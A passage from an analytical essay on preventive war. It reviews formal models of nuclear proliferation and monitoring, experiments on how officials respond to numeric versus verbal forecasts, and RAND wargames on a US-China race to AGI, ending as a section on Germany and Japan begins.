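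Silence doesn't always have this effect. If λ is 0.5, the observer's suspicion never rises above 43 percent, however long it waits. A program that had reached such an easy second stage would probably have produced a weapon already, so the absence of a weapon is some evidence that the program hasn't reached that stage.

In the model, a rival can complete both stages before the observer has had time to become suspicious. *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, an early draft by Bas and Coe, suggests that the Soviet program of 1945 to 1949 fits this pattern. The model can also produce what Bas and Coe call mistaken wars, in which the observer attacks after a long silence and the program turns out to have been stuck in its first stage. The rival did want the weapon, but it was further from getting it than the observer believed. In other cases, suspicion brings the two sides close to war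 before a reassuring report ends the crisis.

"Mistaken" has a narrow meaning here because the model leaves out wars against states with no weapons program. Without a deal, every rival in the model is trying to build the weapon.

### What better monitoring does

Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars because long silences become rarer and because the observer is usually willing to wait longer when a report is more likely to arrive. Its effect on the total number of wars is less clear. The table uses Bas and Coe's formulas and the values above (ε = 0.3, λ = 0.1) to compare an observer that attacks after one silent period with one that attacks only when it has proof. Percentages are rounded.

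| Observer's policy | Chance of a report each period | Rival gets the weapon | Attack on a second-stage program | Mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks after one silent period | 10% | 3% | 29% | 68% |
| Attacks after one silent period | 50% | 5% | 42% | 54% |
| Attacks only on proof | 10% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Attacks only on proof | 50% | 18% | 82% | 0% |

If the observer is impatient, better reports make the rival slightly more likely to get the weapon, because each reassuring report gives it more time. If the observer is patient, better reports make war much more likely, because the observer catches more programs in the second stage. If better intelligence also turned an impatient observer into a patient one, the outcome would move from the first row to the last. Mistaken attacks would disappear, but the rival's chance of getting the weapon would rise from 3 to 18 percent. Few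 observers would change their policy so completely, but this is the reasoning behind Bas and Coe's warning that better monitoring can encourage proliferation.

Attempts to slow a program can backfire for the same reason. A small delay doesn't change how long the observer is willing to wait, so the rival is less likely to succeed before an attack. But a large delay can lead the observer to wait so much longer that the rival becomes more likely to succeed.

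Monitoring also affects whether the two sides can avoid this contest through a deal. In the early draft, a deal over a known second-stage program holds only if the rival would lose more by being caught than it would gain by cheating. With the values used above for the power shift, the costs of war and λ, the observer would need at least a 54 percent chance per period of detecting secret work. Below that, the observer could not enforce a deal, even though both sides would prefer one to war.

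### What the data show

Bas and Coe tested the model on historical nuclear programs. They counted a program as nearing success if the low end of American intelligence's most likely range put the weapon four years away or less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that their data contained 219 cases. In peacetime, the chance of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when success seemed near and 1.9 percent when it seemed further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

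The difference in attacks is in the direction the model predicts, but it rests on very few events, since attacks were rare even when a weapon seemed near. At those rates, 219 cases can include at most 13 attacks. There have been far fewer than 219 separate nuclear programs, so the data must count the same programs repeatedly. In their own draft, Bas and Coe criticize earlier studies for treating such observations as nearly independent. They also had to use American estimates for other potential attackers, such as Israel. The figures on serious consideration are more persuasive because the gap is so large, although for Iran and Libya in the 2000s Bas and Coe had to assume that attacks were seriously considered, since the records were still secret.

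Two well-known strikes fit the model badly. Bas and Coe assumed that no potential attacker thought Iraq was nearing success before 1981, or Syria before 2007, because neither had finished building a suitable reactor. Israel bombed both reactors anyway. An attacker can have good reason to strike this early. Bombing a reactor is much less likely to spread radiation before it starts running, so the best time to strike may pass years before the weapon is ready.

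### Two closing dates

A window can therefore close in two ways. The rival may become too dangerous to attack, as it does in Bas and Coe's model when it gets the weapon. Or it may protect its program so well that a strike would no longer work, even though the weapon is still years away. The state has to strike before the earlier of these two dates, so a precise forecast of the later one doesn't help it.

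Each risk can look tolerable when the state considers it alone. If the rival has a 7 percent chance each year of completing its weapon and an independent 7 percent chance of moving the program out of reach, the combined closing risk is 13.5 percent. Each risk is below the 12 percent threshold, but the combined risk is above it, so the state should strike now.

Israeli defense minister Ehud Barak meant the second date when he said in 2011 that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity". Makovsky (2011) reports in *Israel's Closing Window to Strike Iran* that Barak expected Iran to spread its program over so many sites that a strike would achieve little, whether or not a bomb was near. Barak could not say whether this was two or three quarters of a year away, but he was sure it was not two or three years away.

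Others used the phrase more loosely. *What is the zone of immunity?*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, lists three developments that people cited to support the idea. Iran had an enrichment plant deep underground, a growing stock of enriched uranium, and a growing number of centrifuges. Only the underground plant made the program harder to hit. The other two mainly shortened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, which would end the chance to strike only if Iran could finish before anyone noticed and responded. RUSI thought that unlikely, because inspectors visited often and Iran would need about another year to turn the material into a usable device. It also found almost no evidence that Iran was strengthening the underground plant, so much of the alarm about when the program would become too hard to hit was really about how soon Iran could build a bomb.

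The closing date also depends on who would attack. It came later for the United States than for Israel because the United States had more powerful bombs. Israel could wait past its own closing date only if it trusted the Americans to act before theirs, and Makovsky writes that many Israelis feared their allies would abandon them on the issue. RUSI suspected that Israel also used talk of the zone to persuade its allies to tighten sanctions. A government may therefore announce an earlier closing date than the one it believes in.

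## How the rising rival changes the calculation

A rising rival knows that others are trying to forecast its growth, which the discussion so far has left out. It can hide its progress, turn inspectors away or drag out negotiations, so a forecast of its rise depends partly on what it lets others see. The effect of a more precise forecast then depends on whether both governments were uncertain about when a new weapon would be ready and how much difference it would make, or only the declining state was.

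### When neither side knows

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models uncertainty that both sides share. One state already has a new military technology, and its rival acquires it with probability λ in each period. Neither side can influence or foresee when this will happen. The condition for war is the same as in Bas and Coe's later model of a weapons program known to be in its second stage.

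With the values used earlier for that model, where war causes small losses and the state has a 90 percent chance of winning, a 35-point shift leads to war if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of occurring each period. A 10-point shift leads to war only if that chance exceeds about 42 percent, and a shift of less than about 8 points never leads to war, even if it is certain.

A state decides whether to strike based on the shift in power it expects, so it may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or allow a large one because it seemed unlikely. In Powell's models, by contrast, both sides foresee the shifts, and wars occur just before large, rapid ones.

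The size of the shift can also be uncertain. Under the basic attack condition given at the start, the state attacks if it expects a shift of more than about 7 points. Suppose both governments think no shift and a 12-point shift are equally likely. The average is 6 points, and the rival can keep the peace by conceding 94 percent of today's benefit. If both governments then learn that the shift will be 12 points, the rival would have to concede 148 percent, which is impossible, so the state attacks. Since there is an even chance that they will learn this, finding out the size of the shift in advance raises the chance of war from zero to one half.

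Now suppose that shifts of 4 and 12 points are equally likely. The average is 8 points, and peace would require a concession of 112 percent, so the state attacks. If both governments learn in time that the shift will be only 4 points, the required concession falls to 76 percent and the peace holds. Learning the size of the shift therefore cuts the chance of war from certainty to one half, because the state still attacks if the shift will be 12 points. Neither government hides information in either example, and the effect of a more precise forecast again depends on what the state would have done without it.

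Bas and Coe argue that ignorance about the next military technology usually prevents war. Most new technologies barely change the balance of power, so governments that don't know what is coming should expect a small shift on average. War becomes more likely once they have seen a powerful weapon used elsewhere and can judge what it would do for their rival. The argument resembles the first example, but with "no shift" much more likely. It would fail for governments that already thought a large shift was the most likely outcome.

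Possible shifts in opposite directions also offset each other. Imagine two evenly matched states, each trying to develop a weapon that would give its sole owner an 80 percent chance of winning. If both get it, they are even again. When their chances of success are equal, the expected shift is zero, however powerful the weapon. If one state has a 10 percent chance of success per period and its rival has a 30 percent chance, the expected shift against the first state is:

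0.9 × 0.3 × 30 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 30 = 6 points

The first term is the loss if only the rival succeeds, and the second is the gain if only the first state does. A state in this position may attack before anyone has the weapon. It has even more reason to attack early if it expects whoever succeeds first to start a war to remain the only owner, because then it gains little by waiting. In Fearon's model, the declining state doesn't fear a later war, because power shifts only toward its rival.

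Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand as one of their cases. European ships traded muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, and those tribes attacked others to the south that had none. By some estimates, the fighting killed or drove away more than a quarter of the Maori population. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes expected traders to supply their enemies soon and attacked while their advantage lasted. But muskets also made conquest easier, so these tribes might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their advantage.

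The rival in this model never decides whether to seek the weapon. Bas and Coe think this simplification is reasonable when the weapon is worth far more than it costs and nobody could verify a promise to forgo it.

### Declines that add up

A forecast can be accurate for next year but useless for the years after, which matters because slow declines accumulate. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) summarizes work by Colin Krainin (2017) showing that even a fairly slow shift in power can cause a preventive war if the total shift is large enough. The war need not come at the start of the decline.

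Consider the state that has a 90 percent chance of victory and would suffer little damage in a war. Suppose its chance falls by 1 point per period for five periods and then by 5 points per period for six more, ending at 55 percent. A single drop would have to exceed about 8 points to cause a war, so none of these drops would cause one alone. The state keeps the peace for the first five periods. It then faces six 5-point drops, and the rival cannot concede enough along the way to make up for them, so the state attacks.

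At that point, the state would attack if it could see three periods ahead, but not if it could see only two and assumed the decline would then stop. A longer-range forecast can therefore cause a war that a short-range one would not, provided leaders believe it. The result also depends on the losses from fighting being small. The state in the opening example, which lost 40 points at a rate of 4 per period, never attacked, because its losses from fighting would have been four times as large and it was less likely to win.

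### Hiding how far a program has come

Bas and Coe also consider a rival that is known to be seeking the weapon but whose progress is hard to observe. As in their later model, the declining state waits to strike until the rival seems close to succeeding.

If the state could watch the program perfectly, it would strike just before the weapon was finished, as the original hypothesis predicts. If it could see nothing, its estimate of the completion date would span many years. The chance of the rival finishing in any one year might never seem high enough to justify an attack, and the rival could finish while the state was still waiting. Bas and Coe offer this as one reason why the United States did not act to preserve its early nuclear monopoly.

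Hiding its progress protects the rival only if the state believes that the weapon is very unlikely to be finished in any given period. With the 6 percent threshold above, and if the rival has the same chance of finishing the weapon in each period, the state waits only if it believes that the weapon is at least 17 periods away on average. Otherwise the rival's secrecy leads the state to attack earlier, just as an unknown closing date did.

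The state would ignore the rival's claim to be making slow progress, because the rival would say so whether or not it was true. Inspections can be more convincing. A rival whose program is going badly may admit inspectors to avert an attack, while one that is close to success has a strong reason to keep them out.

### Hiding the decision to arm

A rival may decide not to arm if it knows that arming will provoke an attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, built a two-period model around this choice. Arming costs the rival *k*, and the rival gains *G* in the second period if the declining state doesn't stop it. The declining state detects arming with probability *s* and never receives a false alarm. It then either makes a peaceful offer or attacks, and a war costs the two sides *C* in total.

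If *G* is smaller than *k*, the rival has no reason to arm. If *G* is larger than *k* but smaller than *C*, the rival arms and the state puts up with it, because preventing the shift would cost more than the shift itself. The risk of war arises when *G* is larger than both costs. The state would then attack a rival that it saw arming, so a rival that cannot hide does not arm. Peace also holds if the rival's chance of escaping detection is too small to justify the expense:

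(1 − *s*)*G* ≤ *k*

When detection is too weak for this, neither side can follow a predictable plan. If the state never attacked without evidence, the rival would arm. If the state always attacked, the rival would gain nothing by arming, so the state would have no reason to attack. In the model's solution, the rival arms some of the time, and the state sometimes attacks without evidence. The table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to illustrative values of *G* = 0.4, *C* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1.

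| Chance of detecting arming | Rival arms | War | Share of wars fought against an unarmed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | No wars |

"Unarmed" here means the rival had not tried to arm. Better detection steadily reduces mistaken attacks on unarmed rivals, but it has little effect on the total risk of war until detection reaches 75 percent, when the risk disappears. Below that point, the rival arms more often as detection improves, because the state is less inclined to attack without evidence.

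A concession can fail to stop the rival from arming. Debs and Monteiro show this in a longer version of the model, in which a strike prevents arming for a limited number of periods. A concession large enough to satisfy the rival also makes a strike more attractive, because the strike would keep the rival unarmed for a while without any concession. This can prevent a settlement even between very patient governments.

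Assuming no false alarms is a serious limitation, because real intelligence services make mistakes in both directions. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) allows for both kinds of error. In its model, the rival can build a bomb, not build one, or not build one and open its facilities to prove it. Both sides know how likely the declining state's intelligence service is to report correctly whether there is a bomb. The declining state doesn't know whether its rival would lose little by admitting inspectors or would rather suffer an attack than be seen to give in.

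In the paper's worked example, 90 percent of rivals are defiant. The next table uses the paper's formulas to extend the example to other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Rival builds a bomb | Attack after a report of no bomb, if the rival refuses inspection | Attack overall | Rivals that lose little by inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 73% | 78% | Open up |
| 80% | 74% | 38% | 73% | Open up |
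| 90% | 11% | 0% | 18% | Refuse |
| 95% | 6% | 0% | 9% | Refuse |

If a rival refuses inspection, a state whose intelligence is 80 percent accurate attacks more than a third of the time, even when the rival has built no bomb and the intelligence service correctly reports this. The attack makes sense given what the state knows, because rivals that refuse inspection build bombs so often at this level of accuracy that the chance of a bomb is still 53 percent after a report of none.

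Behavior changes abruptly at an accuracy of about 86 percent. (The article prints 82 percent, but its formula gives 86.) Above that level, the rival seldom builds a bomb, because it would probably be caught, and the state never attacks after a report of no bomb. The state hesitates even after a report of a bomb, because so few rivals are building that the report could easily be a false alarm. Rivals that admitted inspectors at lower accuracy now refuse them, since they can rely on the state's intelligence to clear them. Even so, there are far fewer attacks.

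The rival benefits from this as well, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that it might want to leak information to its enemy. Bas and Coe find instead that a rival gains by hiding its progress, but in their model the rival always wants the weapon, so better surveillance mainly helps the other state time its attack. In the models that let the rival choose whether to build, sufficiently good surveillance discourages it from doing so. To predict the effect of better intelligence, a government therefore has to judge whether the threat of attack can still dissuade its rival from building the weapon.

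Jelnov and colleagues leave out concessions and assume that a strike always succeeds. They also assume that both sides know exactly how accurate the intelligence is, which few governments do. A rival that underestimated the accuracy of the intelligence might build a bomb when it would have been wiser not to. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (2018), a follow-up by the same economists, adds a rival that may want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. In that model too, a state may attack even after its intelligence correctly reports that the rival has no bomb.

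### Stalling for time

A rival can also gain time by dragging out negotiations. Talks often stall for innocent reasons such as illness, bureaucracy or domestic unrest, and a rising rival can use these as excuses for delay. In Dong's two-stage model, the rival is either rising, and grows stronger if talks are delayed, or static, and does not. The declining state sees the delay and must decide whether to attack or wait.

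In the example behind Dong's charts, talks stall by accident 45 percent of the time. Suppose the rival could expect a war to bring it 0.35 of the benefit before its rise and 0.8 after. If the state could tell deliberate delays from accidental ones, it would tolerate an accidental delay as long as it thought the chance of facing a rising rival was below 44 percent. It would sometimes attack after a deliberate delay, so the rival would not stall on purpose and would grow stronger only if an accident held up the talks.

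If the state can't tell whether a delay is deliberate or accidental, its limit falls to 26 percent. Below that level of suspicion, this doubt protects the peace, because the state waits after every delay and a rising rival can stall freely until its rise is complete. Between 26 and 44 percent, the state attacks after every delay. The risk of war rises from zero to at least 45 percent, because accidents alone delay the talks that often. Some of the attacks hit a rival that was never going to rise.

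The rival's excuses for delay also become less believable with repetition. Suppose a stalling rival has a 20 percent chance per period of completing its rise, and the state initially puts the chance that the rival is rising at 10 percent. After four delays in a row with no visible rise, that estimate reaches 53 percent. The estimate would fall instead if accidental delays were very common or if a rising rival would normally have succeeded by then.

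Dong compares two negotiations involving Japan. In 1903 Russia kept delaying its replies in talks over Manchuria, citing procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holiday plans. Japan was patient at first, but came to believe that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces, and went to war in 1904. In 1915 Japan presented China with 21 demands. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, drew out the talks by pleading ill health and the need to consult his president, while China quietly sought support from Britain and the United States. Japan did not expect the effort to succeed and kept negotiating, but eventually had to drop its harshest demands.

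These cases fit the theory, but they differ in more than Japan's level of suspicion. Russia was reinforcing an army, while China was seeking diplomatic backing, and a Japanese attack might have strengthened that backing. The model also makes the rival's rise depend on a delay in reaching agreement, though a state can often keep arming after signing one. Dong finds that the results hold only if the rival is sufficiently unlikely to rise after a prompt agreement.

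### Learning what the rival wants

Even a state that knows exactly how strong its rival will become may not know what the rival will do with that strength. A hostile rival has good reason to act friendly until it has grown. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) argues that limited containment can make friendly behavior more informative. A hostile rival will readily fake cooperation if doing so earns it complete freedom to grow, but it has less reason to pretend if the declining state holds back some of that reward.

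Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and a friendly rival always cooperates. If nine in ten hostile rivals would also cooperate, seeing cooperation lowers the probability that the rival is hostile only from 50 to 47 percent. If containment reduces that share to four in ten, seeing cooperation lowers the probability to 29 percent. In the earlier strike example, a state with no prospect of learning more attacked when the probability of a threat was above 40 percent. After seeing cooperation, that state would still attack in the first case but would hold back in the second.

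Yoder's hedge, unlike the one in the earlier example, also helps the state learn, so it can increase the value of waiting. In his model, what the state learns is enough to dissuade it from preventive war even when it expects a large power shift. War remains rational only when the state knows that the two sides' goals conflict. This limit is important because in Fearon's model both sides want more of the same benefit and each knows it. Even if the rival cooperates today, a later government may have different aims.

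### When a deal is possible

In the models of hidden arming, war often happens because the two sides cannot make an agreement that both would keep. Bas and Coe's *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) presents a theory of when deals to stop nuclear weapons programs are possible. They argue that a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. Deals are most likely either early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the other state believes the program is close to success, and are unlikely in between. They report that the historical record supports this pattern.

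The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal, while a late deal depends on the threat of immediate attack. A late deal must nevertheless offer the rival more, so a rival that expects a late deal has a reason to refuse an early one and keep working. Suppose an early deal is worth 10 to the rival and a late deal 20, and that the rival gets nothing if the other state attacks first. It should refuse the early deal if it thinks it has a better than even chance of reaching the late deal without being attacked.

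A sharper forecast could therefore help or harm an early deal. If it convinces both governments that the program will otherwise lead to a conflict, it gives them a reason to agree. If it also shows that the program will reach its final stage safely, the rival may hold out for better terms. A forecast that the program will probably fail could prevent any deal, because the other state would have little reason to fight or to offer the rival anything.

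Late in the program, firm evidence that the weapon is near makes the threat of attack more believable, and the late deal relies on that threat. The same evidence can also trigger an attack, since a state that learns its rival is in the final stage strikes at once unless it has an agreement it can enforce. As the earlier calculation showed, enforcement may require a better than even chance of detecting secret work in each period. Knowing that the weapon is a year away does not give the state that chance, because it must also be able to tell whether the rival has stopped.

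In the middle, the other state isn't yet alarmed enough to threaten an immediate attack. A report that the rival's program is further along than it seemed could lead to either the more generous deal or the war sooner. A reassuring report would let the rival continue, and a rival that expects a late deal has no reason to correct the report.

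## How officials respond to precise and vague forecasts

The models so far assume that leaders weigh probabilities against losses. But leaders often receive no numerical probability, because many intelligence services prefer words such as "likely" or "very unlikely". In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. The American intelligence agencies explained in a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment, that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

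This policy reflects a fear, similar to the hypothesis, that leaders who receive an exact-looking forecast might trust it too much, stop looking for more evidence and act too soon. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on national security officials and found some evidence of the opposite. However, their experiment changed only the wording of a forecast, not its precision.

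### Exact numbers and narrow forecasts

Forecast precision is how narrow a range of outcomes or dates a forecast allows. It does not depend on whether the analyst describes that range in exact numbers or loose words.

| | Narrow range of dates | Wide range of dates |
|---|---|---|
| In words | The rival will very probably finish its weapon next spring. | The rival might finish its weapon in a few years, or much later. |
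| In numbers | There is a 90 percent chance that the rival will finish between March and May next year. | There is a 10 percent chance that the rival will finish within two years, and a 50 percent chance within fifteen. |

In the earlier examples, a state that knew the closing date could wait safely because it had a forecast from the left column. When analysts use numbers instead of words, leaders learn more exactly what the analysts think, but the analysts don't know any more about the rival.

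Analysts' confidence in an estimate is also distinct from the probability they assign. Two analysts may both put the chance of a breakthrough at 50 percent, one after years of study and the other because she has almost no evidence. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate could change with new information. National security professionals in their experiments took each into account when judging a proposed action. In the strike example, the chance of learning in time is closest to the third component, how much new information could change the estimate.

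### The same risks in words and in numbers

In August 2015 Friedman and colleagues presented three fictional decisions to 208 officials at the National War College: whether to attempt a hostage rescue, whether to launch a drone strike, and whether to help local forces fight an insurgency. A second group of 199 officials, at Air University, considered only one version of the hostage rescue, and 1,458 members of the public answered the full survey online. Most of the officials were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

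Each decision came in a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the risks in words or in numbers. In the neutral version of the hostage rescue, the militant group ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there. The other group read the same chances as 65 percent and 80 percent. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information.

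| Respondents and scenario | Change in support with numbers instead of words | Chance of a gap this large if wording had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials, all decisions | −0.10 | 49% |
| War College officials, neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 | 3% |
| Air University officials, neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 | Under 0.1% |
| Online public, all decisions | −0.45 | Under 0.1% |
| Online public, neutral hostage rescue | −0.98 | Under 0.1% |

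At Air University, numerical forecasts lowered average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 but did not turn the group against the mission. They also raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes equal about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers differ. The War College officials and the online public were also more willing to wait when they had numbers.

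The evidence that numbers make officials less willing to act comes almost entirely from the hostage rescue, the only one of the three decisions in which any version had a clear effect at the War College. With nine versions and only about 70 officials reading each, one clear result could have been chance, but the Air University result makes that unlikely for the hostage rescue. Across all three decisions, the margin of error for the War College officials is about 0.3 points either way, so numbers probably affected them less than they affected the public.

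The experiment gives stronger evidence against the fear that numbers encourage action. Numerical forecasts did not clearly increase support for action among officials or the public in any version of any scenario. Support did not rise even when the odds were good, which suggests that numbers do not amplify whatever the forecast implies. If "precise" means "expressed in numbers", this counts against the hypothesis.

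### Why numbers might discourage action

One possible reason is that numbers are easier to combine. In the neutral rescue, a 65 percent chance of finding the hostages and an 80 percent chance of then saving them make a 52 percent chance of success. If the raid fails, ISIS has a 95 percent chance of killing them, so the overall chance that they die is about 46 percent. A reader who sees "likely" and "very likely" may not notice that the combined chance of success is only slightly better than even.

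The words may also have sounded more favorable than the numbers. Friedman and colleagues converted each phrase into the midpoint of its intended range, but people don't always read such phrases that way. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz found that people usually take "likely" to mean 69 percent and "very likely" to mean 85. On that reading, the mission has a 59 percent chance of success. The difference is larger for the risk to civilians, which one group saw as "unlikely" and the other as 35 percent, because people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. The readers with numbers may simply have thought the mission was more dangerous.

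If so, numbers could have the opposite effect on decisions about a preventive strike. Most of the risks in the rescue came from acting, so readers who had underestimated them would become more cautious on seeing the figures. A declining state also faces a risk from not acting. Leaders who take "unlikely" to mean a 16 percent chance of a rival's breakthrough might become more willing to strike on learning that the analysts meant 35 percent.

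The rescue scenario also gave no deadline and no estimate of the risks of delay. In the earlier model, a state with nothing to lose by waiting waits whenever it might learn something useful, so the officials' support for delay is unsurprising. They might have answered differently if the captors were about to move the hostages. They were also answering a survey about a raid, with no responsibility for the result, and a preventive war against a major power would be a far larger decision.

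Friedman and colleagues leave open whether people who received numbers were more cautious because they reasoned better or because they disliked basing decisions on numbers. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because these people were, if anything, slightly more confident in their choices.

One comparison in the study comes closer to testing a change in the forecast itself. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the intelligence about the compound was right was 50 percent in the pessimistic version and 80 percent in the optimistic one. Respondents generally opposed the pessimistic proposals and supported the optimistic ones. This fits the earlier finding that a sharper forecast leads to action when it moves the estimate past the threshold for acting. The parallel is rough, because the optimistic versions made the mission more promising as well as the outcome more predictable.

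### When officials make the forecast

Numbers had a different effect on people who had to make the estimates. The War College officials also answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Thirty had factual answers and five were forecasts. Some officials answered in percentages, while others chose from seven phrases. The researchers scored the answers by squaring the distance between each estimate and the truth, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

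The officials who used percentages scored 14 percent worse than those who used phrases. The gap shrinks to 6 percent if the phrases have the meanings Mosteller and Youtz found, so its size is uncertain. It seems fairly clear that the officials using percentages did worse because they gave more extreme answers, averaging 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 for those using phrases. Once the researchers accounted for how much this extra certainty hurt the scores of the percentage group, the rest of the gap disappeared.

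In the strike example, a difference of this size can be enough to start a war. Suppose the state has a 75 percent chance of learning in time whether its rival will rise. If its analysts put the chance of the rise at 69 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 0.75 × 34.5 + 0.25 × 50, or about 38, less than the 40 from striking now. If they put it at 76 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.75 × 38 + 0.25 × 50, or 41, so the state strikes. Asking for numbers could therefore lead analysts to write a more alarming report, even if leaders read it more cautiously. When analysts think the rise is unlikely, the same habit would make their report too reassuring.

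The problem may be less serious among good forecasters. Officials and members of the public who scored better than the median in their group did about equally well with numbers and with phrases. Training also seems to help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.

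Going back to words would also have a drawback, because a leader deciding whether to wait would lose some of the information in a good forecaster's numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the broad categories that common phrases express made them less accurate.

### Games about advanced AI

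The research organization RAND runs exercises in which players advise the American president during a simulated crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The "Day After AGI" exercises last about two hours, and a simulated national security advisor leads the discussion. They are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events. According to Rich Girven, who works on the project, the team's first 52 runs used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per run. By 2026, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI had run hundreds of these simulations.

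Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of a scenario that begins with a forecast of a rival's rise. American intelligence agencies tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

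The players had a date for China's breakthrough, but many doubted what would happen on it. They had to judge whether China's timetable was technically believable and whether the American company had achieved what it described. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how each player defined AGI. The date of the breakthrough did not give them a closing date, as the earlier models use the term, because they disagreed about what the breakthrough would change.

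Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. "Aggressive" here covers much more than military force. These players also gave more serious thought to measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players more worried about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt a state to attack.

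This is roughly what the models predict. But the players chose their own beliefs, and people who already favored a hard line on China may have been quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. Every run also used the same 12-month forecast, so the exercise cannot show whether a vaguer forecast would have led to different advice. Players asked for a way to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which suggests they saw value in learning more before committing.

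### What a few games can show

Players in the same room influence one another, so six runs with about a dozen people each provide six group decisions rather than seventy or eighty independent ones. Even if all six groups had given the same advice, the chance that a seventh would disagree could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Comparing two kinds of forecast is harder. Suppose three groups receive a precise forecast and three a vague one, and three of the six recommend force. Even if the forecast made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that all three had received the same kind of forecast.

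RAND's later reports have the same limitation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants. The limitation applies even more strongly to a single session of Breakwater, RAND's 2026 game about rivalry under uncertainty over AI progress, because one unusual player out of only two can decide how the game goes.

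An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, argues that the main value of a wargame played once or twice is in showing how and why players reach their decisions. A game can show that players misunderstand a forecast or disagree about what AGI means, but not how often real officials would do the same. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that players' backgrounds affect the results and that wargames tend to encourage action. This is a particular problem for studying preventive war, in which one of the main choices is to do nothing.

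Larger games allow firmer comparisons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, simulated a crisis between two nuclear states with 580 players in 115 teams. They varied only whether a team's nuclear command systems had cyber weaknesses and whether the team could exploit weaknesses in the enemy's. Fear and uncertainty about their own weaknesses did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence in their ability to disable the enemy's systems was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's forces more aggressively.

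This gives the hypothesis some support, since certainty made players more aggressive and uncertainty did not make them strike first. But the certainty was about how well an attack would work, which in the strike example would mean a lower expected loss from attacking. A precise forecast of the rival's growth might not have the same effect.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the American policy institute CSIS, describes crisis games held in 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied how much players knew about a rival's use of military AI, which is also knowledge about the rival's present strength. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would have to tell some teams that the rival will overtake them in about five years, and others that it could happen at any time from next year to a decade from now. The size of the shift and the cost of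 a strike would have to be the same for all teams.

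## Germany and Japan facing a forecast date of decline

In a few cases, leaders recorded how far they expected their position to decline, by when, and on what evidence. German generals did this several times between 1875 and 1914, as did Japanese officials in 1941. The table compares their forecasts with Britain's view of Germany in the 1920s, which did not include a date.

| Decision | Expected decline | Expected date | Evidence | Outcome |
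|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany toward France, 1875 | France ready for a war of revenge | 1877 | A French army bill and purchases of horses | No war |
| Germany toward Russia, 1887 | Germany's lead in weapons fades | From about 1889 | Russian army reforms, forts and railways | No war |
| Germany toward Russia and France, 1914 | Germany can no longer win on two fronts | 1916 or 1917 | A Russian army program and new railways | War |
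| Japan toward the United States, 1941 | Oil runs out, and the fleet falls from about 70 to 30 percent of the American one | Oil in 1942 or 1943, fleet by 1944 | Fuel stocks and American shipbuilding plans | War |
| Britain toward Germany, 1920s | Recovery of unknown size | None | German diplomacy | Cooperation |

### Germany in 1875 and 1887

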